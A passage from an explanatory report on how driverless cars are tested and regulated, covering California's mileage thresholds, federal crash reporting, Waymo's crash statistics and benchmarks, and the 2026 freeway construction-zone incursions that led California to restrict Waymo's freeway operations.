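| Driverless testing | 50,000 miles with a safety driver | 10,000 with a safety driver | 500,000 with a safety driver |
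| Driverless deployment | 50,000 driverless miles | 10,000 driverless | 500,000 driverless, on top of the 500,000 above |
| Change to a driverless testing permit | 25,000 with a safety driver | 10,000 with a safety driver | 250,000 with a safety driver |
| Change to a deployment permit | 25,000, with or without a safety driver | 10,000, with or without | 250,000, with or without |

Secondary accounts disagree about the second row. For ordinary cars, the California State Assembly's hearing paper mentions the 50,000 miles with a safety driver but not the driverless miles. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, gives totals of 100,000 miles for a car and a million for a truck, which match the regulation. The regulation allows truck companies to drive most of their miles in other states. *California sets rules for driverless trucking* (Cannon, 2026) gives the California minimum as 100,000 miles, but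 that is the minimum for each of the two stages, so the total is 200,000.

Suppose human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles on the streets where a robotaxi will work. That is about 0.19 crashes per 50,000 miles, so an average human driver would have an 83% chance of driving that far without one. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 15% chance. By the zero-failure rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash show only that the car's rate is below 60 per million miles, or 16 times the human rate. Showing that its rate is no higher than the human rate would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. For deaths, RAND's figure is 275 million miles, about 5,500 times the 50,000 miles in this example.

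Combining the two stages doesn't help much, because a clean record in the first 50,000 miles reflects the safety driver as well as the system.

Trucks have to drive ten times as far, 500,000 miles, but the result is similar. The right benchmark would be the crash rate of human-driven heavy trucks on the same kinds of road. RAND's national rates cover all vehicles, so they are only a rough substitute. At those rates, 500,000 miles of driving would lead to about 0.95 reported crashes, 0.39 reported injuries and 0.005 deaths, and an average driver would have a 39% chance of having no reported crash. Whatever the correct truck rate is, 500,000 miles without an event can't show a rate below six events per million miles, or one every 167,000 miles. Many long-haul drivers cover that distance in two years, and a truck that injured somebody that often would be dangerous.

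### What a short test can do

The thresholds make more sense as a screen for common faults. In 50,000 miles, a fault that appears every 5,000 miles on average is almost certain to show up, one that appears every 20,000 miles has a 92% chance, and one that appears every million miles has a 5% chance. At the disengagement rates reported for 2025, Nuro's test cars would have had about 77 disengagements over that distance, and Waymo's would have had two or three. The test is therefore most informative about immature systems, which regulators most need to keep off the road.

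The regulations set no maximum number of crashes or failures, so finding a fault doesn't by itself block a permit. The company submits its mileage and recent incident reports, and the department decides whether the cars pose an "unreasonable risk". The miles mainly ensure that the department has some recent evidence to look at.

The driverless miles also test the company, which has to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, direct its fleet away from a closed area, and retrieve a car that has stopped in a live lane. Testing with a safety driver gives the company little practice at these tasks, because the person in the car can drive it away. A company that runs 50,000 driverless miles will have had to practice at least some of these tasks, and its record of immobilizations goes into the deployment application.

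The miles must also be spread "throughout" the operating domain, so a company can't drive them all around one quiet block. But this leaves less evidence about each driving condition. If a tenth of the miles are in heavy rain, the test contains 5,000 rainy miles, and completing them without an event shows only that the rate in heavy rain is below one event every 1,700 miles.

### New software and new cities

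Both RAND's formula and the zero-failure rule assume that the car and its roads don't change. After an update or a move to a new city, earlier miles count as evidence only to the extent that the new version or city resembles the old one.

Zhao and colleagues quantify this with a second theorem. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which in their 90% example is enough to support the claim that it is as safe as human drivers. The company then releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% sure, B needs about 19 million miles of its own without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed. The same figures apply if A and B are cities instead of versions.

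The last result arises because the assessor had strong direct evidence for A's design, but for B has only a comparison with A, which has a 20% chance of being wrong. The result looks odd because the assessor seems to know more about B than anyone knew about A at the start. But more driving by A can't remove the doubt about the comparison, since only B's own miles can reveal a new flaw in B.

In California, a company with a deployment permit must apply for an amendment and drive extra test miles to enter a new area, use a new type of road, raise its top speed by more than 15 mph, add a vehicle model, remove a restriction, change its level of automation or change its hours. Extending its service by an hour in the evening, for example, requires another 25,000 miles. Software updates are not on the list, so a company can retrain its whole driving system and send the new version to every car without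 driving any extra test miles.

The California DMV's testing forms now record the software version so that the department can track risks by version, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). The department also proposed requiring companies to send in a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change. It dropped the idea after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and the work would be burdensome, according to its final reasons. It can still request a safety case when it wants one.

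There is a good argument for leaving updates off the list. Many fix faults, and a company that had to drive 25,000 miles before releasing each fix would leave the faulty version on the road in the meantime. But this argument supports a quick check of each update rather than none, and the mileage rules don't provide one.

The truck industry objected that the list covered too much. Commenting on a revised draft, SVLG, a Silicon Valley business group, complained that a company would have to drive 250,000 miles for changes that "seem arbitrary", such as new hours or a few more local roads. The complaint is reasonable for local roads, since a few extra streets of a familiar kind probably change the risk less than a large software update does. New hours can matter more, because testing a system only by day provides little evidence of how it drives at night.

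The rules on out-of-state truck miles are closer to the statistical argument. The California DMV accepts miles driven elsewhere if they were in the intended operating domain, or in one with similar enough road types, speeds, climate and signs. In effect, the DMV is judging how confident it can be that city B is like city A. It still requires some miles in California, in case that judgment is wrong.

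A company can drive many miles and still have very little experience of a particular hazard. Waymo had driven more than 300 million driverless miles when California barred it from freeways because its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. Most of those miles could provide no evidence of how its cars handled a closed freeway lane.

### What simulation adds

Simulation is the obvious way to get more miles. By 2020, Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, 500 times as many as it had driven on roads. If simulated miles were as good evidence of safety as real ones, that would have been enough to meet most of the mileage requirements in RAND's table.

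Simulated miles don't count the same as real ones, but they can answer part of the question. The rate of a certain kind of crash is the frequency of a dangerous situation multiplied by the chance that the car crashes in it. In a hypothetical example, road data show that another driver cuts in dangerously close once every 10,000 miles. Engineers simulate 100,000 of these moments, varying the speeds and distances, and the car crashes in 20 of them. The estimated crash rate is then one every 50 million miles. Showing from road driving alone that the rate is no higher than that would take 150 million miles without such a crash.

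Simulation is especially useful for software updates because it provides a quick check that the mileage rules lack. Engineers can run a new version overnight through every difficult situation that earlier versions encountered, without endangering anyone, to check whether a fix for one problem has caused another.

The weakness is that the result depends on the simulator. If real drivers brake later than simulated ones, the true chance of a crash in the example might be ten times higher, and running more simulations wouldn't reveal the error. Simulation also can't show how often a situation occurs on real roads, or include one that nobody thought of. If traffic lights never lose power in the simulator, a car could drive a billion simulated miles without incident and still come to a halt in the first real power cut.

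For this reason, Zhao and colleagues use clean simulated driving to strengthen the prior confidence θ, and keep the road miles n separate. The California DMV's regulation has a similar effect. A company seeking to amend its deployment permit may support its updated safety case with simulation, but it still has to drive the 25,000 miles on public roads. Those miles are too few to measure a crash rate, but engineers can use them to find where the simulator was wrong.

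## What does the crash record show, and who can check it?

Waymo has driven enough miles on city streets for researchers to measure several of its crash rates directly. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and an outside study reached nearly the same figure. The evidence on deaths is still too limited to support a similar claim. Outsiders can't calculate driverless crash rates for Waymo's American competitors, because the federal government requires companies to report their crashes but not their miles.

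### What companies must report

Before NHTSA issued the Standing General Order in June 2021, it learned about crashes involving automation haphazardly, from news reports, the police or companies that chose to contact it, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The order now names 106 companies, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. These companies, which include carmakers, software developers and fleet operators, must report crashes involving Level 2 driver assistance as well as automated driving.

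NHTSA's current crash-reporting order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), requires a company to report a crash on a public road if the driving system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash in which the system handed back control just before impact. The order also covers crashes in which the company's car made no contact but allegedly helped to cause the collision, for example by braking so sharply that the driver behind swerved into a cyclist. The reporting deadline runs from when the company first hears of the crash from any source, even an unverified news story.

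A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving, the five-day deadline also applies if any vehicle needed a tow. Reports of less serious crashes involving automated driving are due by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, a company must report the crash only if the automated car was the sole vehicle involved or hit something. A company that reports late, incompletely or falsely risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

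NHTSA publishes the reports every month, but companies can ask it to withhold three items that an outside engineer would especially want: the software version, whether the car was inside its operating domain, and the written description of the crash. Outsiders can't tell whether an update caused a run of crashes if they don't know the version. Without the description, they may learn that a robotaxi hit a cyclist but not how it happened.

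### Fewer reports, and still no miles

The current version took effect in June 2025 and loosened the rules. Companies previously had one day to report a death, a hospital visit or a crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA says this deadline forced them to keep staff on call at weekends, while its own follow-up often came several days later. Companies also had to report every automated-driving crash, however minor. They no longer have to report many crashes in which another driver bumps a stationary robotaxi, so a fall in reports after June 2025 doesn't necessarily mean the cars improved.

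NHTSA asked for comments on its crash-reporting order in March 2026, received fourteen, and left the order unchanged. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it declined to collect data on mileage or near misses, or to have the reports independently verified. The agency regards the order as a way to detect defects early and says it is not currently meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons. If a crash looks suspicious, the agency can ask for the company's mileage during an investigation. It is also drafting a rule to write the reporting requirements into its regulations.

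The order seems to work as an early warning. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged automated-driving crashes between mid-June and the end of 2025. By July 2026, its conversations with companies about their reports, including reports on driver assistance, had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

The case against collecting mileage data is weaker. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company with more crashes may simply have more cars driving many more miles. The agency objects partly because of the paperwork. It estimates that paperwork for the whole order takes 19,208 hours a year, and it expects 67 companies to report automated-driving crashes. If each of them spent two hours a month adding up its miles, the total would rise by about 1,600 hours, or 8%.

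### Waymo's results through June 2026

Waymo fills the gap for its own fleet by publishing its mileage. Over 271.3 million driverless miles, its cars were in three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 58, so Waymo reports a reduction of 95%. Its cars were in about 183 crashes with any reported injury, compared with an expected 1,024 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was also 82% for crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle. All these figures include crashes regardless of fault.

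The 95% reduction is based on only three serious-injury crashes. Even if the human benchmark were exact, a count that small would be consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also needs a police report to classify an injury as serious, and marks the case "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived by the time it publishes. Three additional serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction to 90%.

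The injury figures differ a good deal between cities:

| Area | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human benchmark varies more between cities than Waymo's crash rate does. Waymo's cars have slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the percentage reduction is much larger in San Francisco because the benchmark there is more than three times as high. The credibility of the percentages therefore depends on how Waymo calculates the benchmark.

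### How Waymo estimates what human drivers would have done

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where its cars operate. They keep only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets, which excludes freeways.

They then count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi company knows only its own cars' miles, so its rate is crashed vehicles per mile. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's rate with crashes per mile would make its cars look almost twice as bad as they are.

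The researchers next adjust for location, weighting each part of a county by how much Waymo drives there. They do this because crashes are more common in dense neighborhoods, where robotaxis do much of their driving.

Finally, the researchers correct for crashes that are never reported to the police. A national estimate puts the unreported share at 32% of injury crashes, so they count every 68 reported crashes as 100, which raises the injury benchmark by almost half. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. The national estimate may be wrong for San Francisco or Atlanta, but no plausible error would eliminate the reduction. The researchers don't correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments or serious injuries, where some human crashes are probably missing too, so those comparisons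 may slightly understate Waymo's advantage.

Other choices favor the company. Nearly half of Waymo's recent California miles were driven with nobody in the car, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt, so some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than better driving. The airbag figure is a useful check because airbags can go off in an empty car, and it shows the same 82% reduction.

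The benchmark also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, and old cars. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis would make its present traffic safer, but it is easier to beat than a benchmark of sober, rested drivers in newer cars. Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a local crash rate for unimpaired drivers alone.

Time of day could bias the comparison in either direction. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the official mileage figures are annual averages, so the researchers can't adjust for the hours when robotaxis are busiest. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so any freeway miles in Waymo's total would make its crash rate look better against a benchmark that excludes them. A surface-street benchmark also provides no evidence about the freeway driving that California stopped in November 2026.

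Outsiders can download the federal report numbers behind Waymo's crash counts and redo most of the analysis, but they have to take Waymo's national mileage total largely on trust. Still, Waymo's true injury rate would match the human one only if the company had overstated its miles more than fivefold, and an error that large would probably show up in California's mileage data.

### The insurers' study

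The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, did its own analysis of the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers removed hundreds of duplicates, then discarded about a quarter of the remaining reports because the driving system had been off, the car wasn't on a public road or no real crash had taken place. That left 736 crashes.

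Many of these crashes were scrapes that a human driver would not have reported. The researchers therefore judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police after each one. They decided that a person would call if an airbag deployed, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard, including 64 that involved a Waymo car with no human driver.

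Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost exactly the reduction Waymo reports for its much longer record. The agreement is reassuring because IIHS sorted the crashes by its own method. But it had to use Waymo's mileage figures and the companies' accounts of the crashes.

The IIHS results vary by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was too small to show a difference in either direction. The San Francisco reduction is much smaller than the 90% in Waymo's table. The two figures measure different things, because IIHS included crashes without injuries and Waymo's figure covers a longer period, but the gap is still a good reason not to quote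 90% as Waymo's general reduction in crashes.

IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He also said the current data system wasn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. IIHS could calculate a crash rate for only one company because no other company's mileage was available.

### What the types of crash reveal

Researchers can compare the kinds of crash that driverless cars and human drivers have even without mileage data. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the federal reports with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Jang used an AI language model to sort the companies' written descriptions into standard crash types, and accepted a difference only if it held under several definitions of a reportable crash.

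Two types of crash made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones every time. For single-vehicle crashes, such as hitting a pole, the driverless share was between about a fifth and just over half of the human share, depending on the definition. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, it was between a quarter and a half. The second result is less secure because Jang could not directly check how accurately the model classified these turning crashes.

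In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times it was hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. This could mean that driverless cars are good at not hitting things, or that they brake in ways other drivers don't expect. Jang argues against the second explanation because the driverless cars hit from behind were no more likely than human-driven ones to be standing still. But that doesn't rule out hard braking by a car that is still moving when it is hit.

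A mix of crash types doesn't show how often a fleet crashes. If one company's cars had five times as many crashes of every kind as another's, the two mixes would be identical. The study also has relatively little data on Waymo's competitors, because Waymo accounts for 79% of the driverless crashes even under the broader of Jang's two definitions.

Jang's account of the problems in the federal data may be more useful than the comparison. Waymo enters "None" for the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who selects "None" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Tow counts are also misleading, because operators tow undamaged cars that can't resume driving by themselves. In 791 crashes only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. About half of the driverless crashes involved an empty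 car, which explains about 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes injured somebody.

The companies' written descriptions leave out facts and can mislead. In at least 18% of the crashes in which an airbag deployed, the description didn't mention the airbag, although the company had ticked the box for it elsewhere on the form. In 26 crashes, the points of contact showed that the automated car did the hitting, but the language model identified only seven of these from the descriptions. A person skimming thousands of reports might make the same mistake.

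### Does anyone know about deaths?

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who has long studied self-driving car safety, thinks Waymo needs about a billion miles of driving before anyone can judge its record on deaths. "No one has enough data to know anything about fatalities yet," he told The New Republic for its article *Waymos Aren't Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. According to the article, Waymo has backed away from a claim that its technology was already reducing deaths.

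His figure is reasonable because, at the national rate, human drivers would cause about 13 deaths in a billion miles, enough to distinguish a large reduction from chance. At its November 2026 pace, Waymo will reach a billion miles around the start of 2029, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* takes the opposing view, that nobody needs to wait. It responds to a Bloomberg article in which David Zipper wrote that the safety of robotaxis was still unknown, and points out that when an outcome is very rare, researchers normally study a related one that is more common. If Waymo's cars hit fewer pedestrians, set off fewer airbags and seriously injure fewer people, they are very likely to kill fewer people as well.

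Part of the dispute was over how to compare Waymo's fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles and been involved in two fatal crashes. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a light. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and was then killed by another vehicle. Counting both, Waymo's cars were involved in one fatal crash per 64 million miles. Zipper compared that with the number of miles Americans drive per death, which is a different kind of rate. The Argument estimates that human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 56 million miles, a slightly worse rate than Waymo's.

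Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo a third of one death and a seventh of the other, or 0.47 in all. That works out to one death per 270 million miles for Waymo, against one per 80 million for human drivers. Depending on the method, the same two crashes make Waymo's cars look about as safe as human drivers or more than three times safer, and one more death could change both results. Koopman and The Argument agree that the deaths alone can't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

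People disagree about how well Waymo's injury rate predicts its death rate. It is a good guide if serious crashes turn fatal about as often for Waymo's cars as for human drivers. There is some reason to expect fewer deaths, because speeding and drinking play a large part in those caused by human drivers. But software can have a rare fault that injures nobody for 200 million miles and then kills several people at once. Waymo suspended service in San Antonio in 2026 after one of its cars was swept onto a flooded road, a danger that years of minor crashes in Phoenix would not have revealed. Waymo's record also includes almost no driving in snow.

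A city can rely on the injury data when deciding whether to admit Waymo's present service on its surface streets, if its roads and weather resemble those where the cars already drive. It can also reasonably expect fewer deaths, but the data are not good enough to estimate how many lives the cars save. Any such estimate would be even less reliable for freeways, northern winters or another company's cars.

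### Tesla and the other operators

Of the 159 crashes that IIHS thought a person would have reported to the police, 89 involved Waymo, 50 involved Cruise, 10 involved Zoox and 10 involved other companies. These counts include cars with safety drivers. Zoox's 10 could reflect an excellent system or very little driving. The reports don't contain enough information to tell which, and Cruise's 50 are just as hard to interpret.

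Tesla's paid service began after the study period, and Tesla, like Waymo's other competitors, doesn't publish its driverless miles. Some of its cars have carried an employee and others haven't, so a fair comparison would need separate miles and crashes for each group.

Timothy Lee's publication, Understanding AI, regularly checks Waymo's crash reports and has occasionally found errors in them. Lee told The Argument that Waymo "is clearly more transparent than Tesla". He could think of nothing obvious that Waymo should add to its crash statistics, though he would have preferred someone other than Waymo to analyze them. IIHS has since done some of that analysis.

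The current rules give other companies little reason to publish their mileage as Waymo does. Publishing it lets critics calculate a company's crash rate, and a company that keeps it private can dismiss any comparison as unfair. California's new monthly mileage reports should make comparisons harder to dismiss for cars deployed there, but Tesla launched its paid service in Texas, and the federal order doesn't require companies to report their mileage in any state.

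## Do limits on where a car may drive work as a safety control?

Waymo's published injury figures compare its cars with people driving on city streets, so they are poor evidence of how the cars behave on freeways. A regulator that lacks evidence about one kind of driving can forbid it and allow the rest. California did this to Waymo in November 2026, with mixed results. The order limited the effects of a known fault and let the city service continue. But Waymo had been permitted to drive on freeways for at least 20 months by then, and the permission did not keep its cars out of construction zones, which appear and disappear on roads the cars are otherwise allowed to use.

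### How companies write a domain down

SAE International's definition of an operating domain covers the environment, geography, time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. ISO 34503, a 2023 international standard, sorts the same conditions into scenery (roads, junctions and structures), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the car's own speed).

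Engineers also use a six-layer model from PEGASUS, a German research project. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) lists the layers: (1) the layout of the road, (2) road furniture, such as signs and barriers, and traffic rules, (3) temporary modifications, (4) things that move, (5) weather and light, and (6) digital data. A permanent concrete barrier belongs to the second layer, while a row of cones that a crew put out tonight belongs to the third, even if it closes the same lane.

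Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which the company filed with California's utilities commission, is less than two pages long, excluding the map. The first two columns of the table below summarize it, and the third lists the usual ways a car or its operator can check each condition.

| Condition | What Waymo declares | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Everything inside a mapped boundary | Compare the car's position with the map |
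| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots, driveways | Look up the road on the map |
| Speed | All speed limits | Map and road signs |
| Hours | Day and night | A clock |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no driverless operation with widespread snow or ice on the road | Forecasts and the car's sensors |

This domain is very broad. Inside the boundary, the statement excludes only widespread snow or ice for driverless cars. It doesn't mention construction zones, so a freeway with a closed lane is still part of the domain as written, and the car is supposed to handle it.

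### Noticing the edge and stopping

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, adopted in April 2026, requires a company to certify that its cars are "designed to be incapable" of driving themselves outside the declared area. The company must also list the conditions its cars can't handle reliably, or explain how the system will safely disengage when it meets them. The rules give snow, fog, black ice and construction zones as examples. The company must also describe what the car does when it is outside its domain, such as handing over to a driver, moving out of the traffic lanes, or continuing until it reaches a safe place to stop.

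Waymo may stop sending out cars when snow is forecast. If snow starts to settle during a ride, the car has to detect it, determine that it is more than a dusting, and find a place to park out of traffic, which is its minimal risk condition. If a safety driver is aboard, the car also alerts the driver, who may take over and finish the trip.

A car can detect a hazard and still respond badly. Waymo recalled its software in May 2026 because a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane on a faster road might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had no permanent fix, so it narrowed the domain in which its cars could drive. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall shows that every affected car had tighter weather limits and updated maps by 20 April, before the recall. A company can tighten such limits much faster than it can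 develop software that judges the depth of water.

Freeways leave less room for a late decision. A car braking gently (2 meters per second squared) from 65 mph needs about 210 meters to stop, so it has to recognize a closure from at least that far away. If it brakes harder, the driver behind may hit it. The shoulder, where a car would normally pull over, may be part of the construction site.

### Declared, permitted and real conditions

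A company proposes its own operating domain, and the DMV approves it if satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, according to the utilities commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026). The commission then reviews the plan for passengers' safety but leaves oversight of the driving to the DMV. When San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled Waymo cars could block its trolley tracks, commission staff replied that this was outside their review.

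The California DMV itself sets some of the limits on where heavy trucks may drive. They must use routes that are legal for their size and weight, and they must stay off local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless the road is on a direct route between places like depots and fueling stations. According to the DMV's final reasons, it also wanted companies to submit every specific route, but dropped that requirement after companies argued that the list would be too burdensome to maintain.

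The DMV often permits much more than a company uses. Before 21 November 2025, Waymo's permitted area in Northern California was the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. The DMV then added San Diego and other places, but Waymo had no timetable for most of them. The DMV had also approved freeway driving by March 2025, but Waymo didn't open it to the public until that November. Waymo also reserves the right to restrict some or all of its cars at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather. Much of the day-to-day caution is therefore the company's own choice.

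The conditions a car meets can differ from both the declared and the permitted domain. A stretch of US 101 may be an ordinary freeway at two in the afternoon and a construction zone at midnight. The road type, the speed limit and the car's position on the map would be the same at both times, and so would the result of every check in the table above except the weather.

### Waymo on the freeway

On 11 April 2026, about five months after Waymo opened freeway rides to the public, one of its cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp closure signs and into a construction zone. This was the first reported incident of its kind. Waymo cars there did the same five times on 19 April, and on 18 May seven in the Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo stopped its freeway rides that month and told Quartz (2026) that it had "voluntarily restricted freeway operations"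 while making improvements.

On 8 June Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two reasons why a car might drive into a freeway construction zone at speed. It might fail to recognize the zone, or it might be "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". In the second case, a car could in principle detect the cones and still drive into the zone because its software rated another hazard as more dangerous.

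On 16 June, Waymo began updating its cars' software so that they would avoid closed construction zones and detect when they were in one. It also added operating procedures. Freeway rides began to return on 29 July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. A day later another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Waymo said that the cars on US 101 hit nothing and nobody was hurt there (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*).

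On 11 November, the DMV restricted Waymo's driverless permits for both commercial service and testing. It called the company's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The public learned of the order six days later from the San Francisco Business Times. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The order was still in force on 19 November, and by early December no news had appeared that it had been lifted.

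Waymo's halt in other states was voluntary, since California's order had no force there.

### Why the warning signs were hard to see

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would have been a poor guide to the risk of cars entering closed freeway lanes, even if the figure had included plenty of freeway driving. A car that enters a closed lane and leaves without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count. The incursions on US 101 could have happened every week without changing Waymo's injury rate, until a car hit a worker on foot.

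California's new reports have the same gap. A car that drives through a construction zone without getting stuck doesn't count as an immobilization. The hard-braking reports cover only testing, and the system-failure reports apply only when a test driver takes over. A police officer can write a notice of noncompliance, but only if the officer is there to see the car.

The incursions also came in clusters. The 16 that the reports describe up to 5 November happened on just four days. Because the cars share software, a fleet can go a long time without trouble and then have several failures in one night.

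That makes a period without incursions weak evidence that a fix has worked. The incursions on US 101 came 99 days after Waymo's cars returned to freeways. Before the first fix, the cars had gone about five months without a reported incursion while running the faulty software. They probably drove fewer freeway miles in those early months, so the two periods aren't strictly comparable. But if three months without a reported incursion were enough to pass the fixed software in October, the original software would also have passed in March.

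Counting construction zones would be more informative than counting months or miles. If a fleet passed 3,000 separate closures without entering one, the zero-failure rule would give 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in a thousand. The closures would have to be separate because 300 cars passing the same well-marked cones would show little about how the cars handle a badly marked ramp elsewhere.

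The recall was supposed to keep cars out of closed freeway lanes, but within five months three of them were in one. It isn't clear whether the June fix failed to correct the original fault. The cars on US 101 may have had the same fault as those in May, or a different one that led to the same mistake. The car on Interstate 280 faced a different problem, because it had to recognize that police cars were deliberately holding up traffic.

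### Powers between a warning and a shutdown

The DMV could remove freeways from Waymo's service because of powers it had gained only that April. Under the earlier rules, it could suspend or revoke a company's permit but had no lesser penalty. The California State Assembly found that the DMV had suspended or revoked the permits of just two companies. When the DMV wanted Cruise to run fewer cars in 2023, it had to negotiate a voluntary cut.

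The department can now order a company to do any of the following:

- run fewer cars in a given area
- stay out of certain places, road types or weather
- operate for fewer hours
- put a test driver or support worker back in the car

An ordinary restriction requires 30 days' written notice, but if the department finds an imminent hazard, the restriction can take effect at once. The company then has five days to ask for a hearing, which the department must hold within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. To end it, the company submits data on how it has dealt with the problem, and the department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied.

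The old choice was a weakness because a full suspension is too severe for most faults. Suspending Waymo's permit over the freeway incursions would have stopped all of its roughly 357,000 weekly rides in California, including those on streets where its record is good. By Waymo's own figures, moving a million miles of city driving from its cars to human drivers would lead to about three more injury crashes. A regulator that knows this will reasonably hesitate to suspend, and the company can count on that. With a smaller penalty available, the regulator can act on less evidence because a mistaken penalty would do less harm.

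One of the department's older powers, by contrast, lets it immediately suspend vehicles that are under an open federal recall of their driving system. In June 2026, the department could have used this power to take every recalled Waymo in California off residential streets as well as freeways, even though the recall described the fault only on freeways.

A restriction can also be too narrow. By removing only freeways from where the cars may drive, the DMV in effect assumes that the danger is low elsewhere. This is fairly plausible for construction zones, since cars move more slowly on city streets and have more places to stop. I find it less convincing for the incident on Interstate 280, because police often direct traffic on city streets too. A regulator that can always choose a mild measure might also keep choosing one after the evidence justifies a suspension.

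### Can a map fence off a construction zone?

A boundary on a map works well for things that stay put, but construction zones, crashes and police roadblocks come and go, and the map will always miss some of them. If the company instead excludes all construction zones, wherever they are, the car has to recognize one to know that it has left its domain. The safeguard then depends on the same ability whose failure it is supposed to guard against. Waymo's cars may have failed to recognize construction zones in April and May.

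This is a strong objection, but it applies less to planned closures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that the incursions in April and May involved "pre-planned" construction zones. A company could collect the construction schedules and route its cars around those zones without relying on the cars' cameras. California's rules already require companies to have a process for continually updating their maps, and to consider reliable public information when doing so. Routing by schedule would reduce surprises but not eliminate them, because crews sometimes start early, finish late or close a different lane.

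A company can also close a road to the whole fleet after one car has trouble there. If the three cars on US 101 arrived far enough apart, a warning from the first could have kept the other two out. But this works only if the first car, or someone watching it, detects that something is wrong. That is presumably one reason Waymo's June update enabled the cars to detect when they were already inside a construction zone.

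The California DMV's 2026 rules let local emergency officials declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of receiving the officials' message. Because the order comes from outside the car, it works even if the car can't recognize a fire or a flood. However, a car traveling at 65 mph covers more than two miles in two minutes. The control also depends on officials sending the message, and it is meant for emergencies rather than routine roadworks.

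Excluding a much larger area is cruder but more reliable. A company that can't trust its cars around freeway construction can keep them off freeways altogether, or only at night if that is when crews do most of their work. California took the first approach. This restriction gives up many safe trips to prevent a few dangerous ones, so it is reasonable as a temporary measure but wasteful as a permanent rule.

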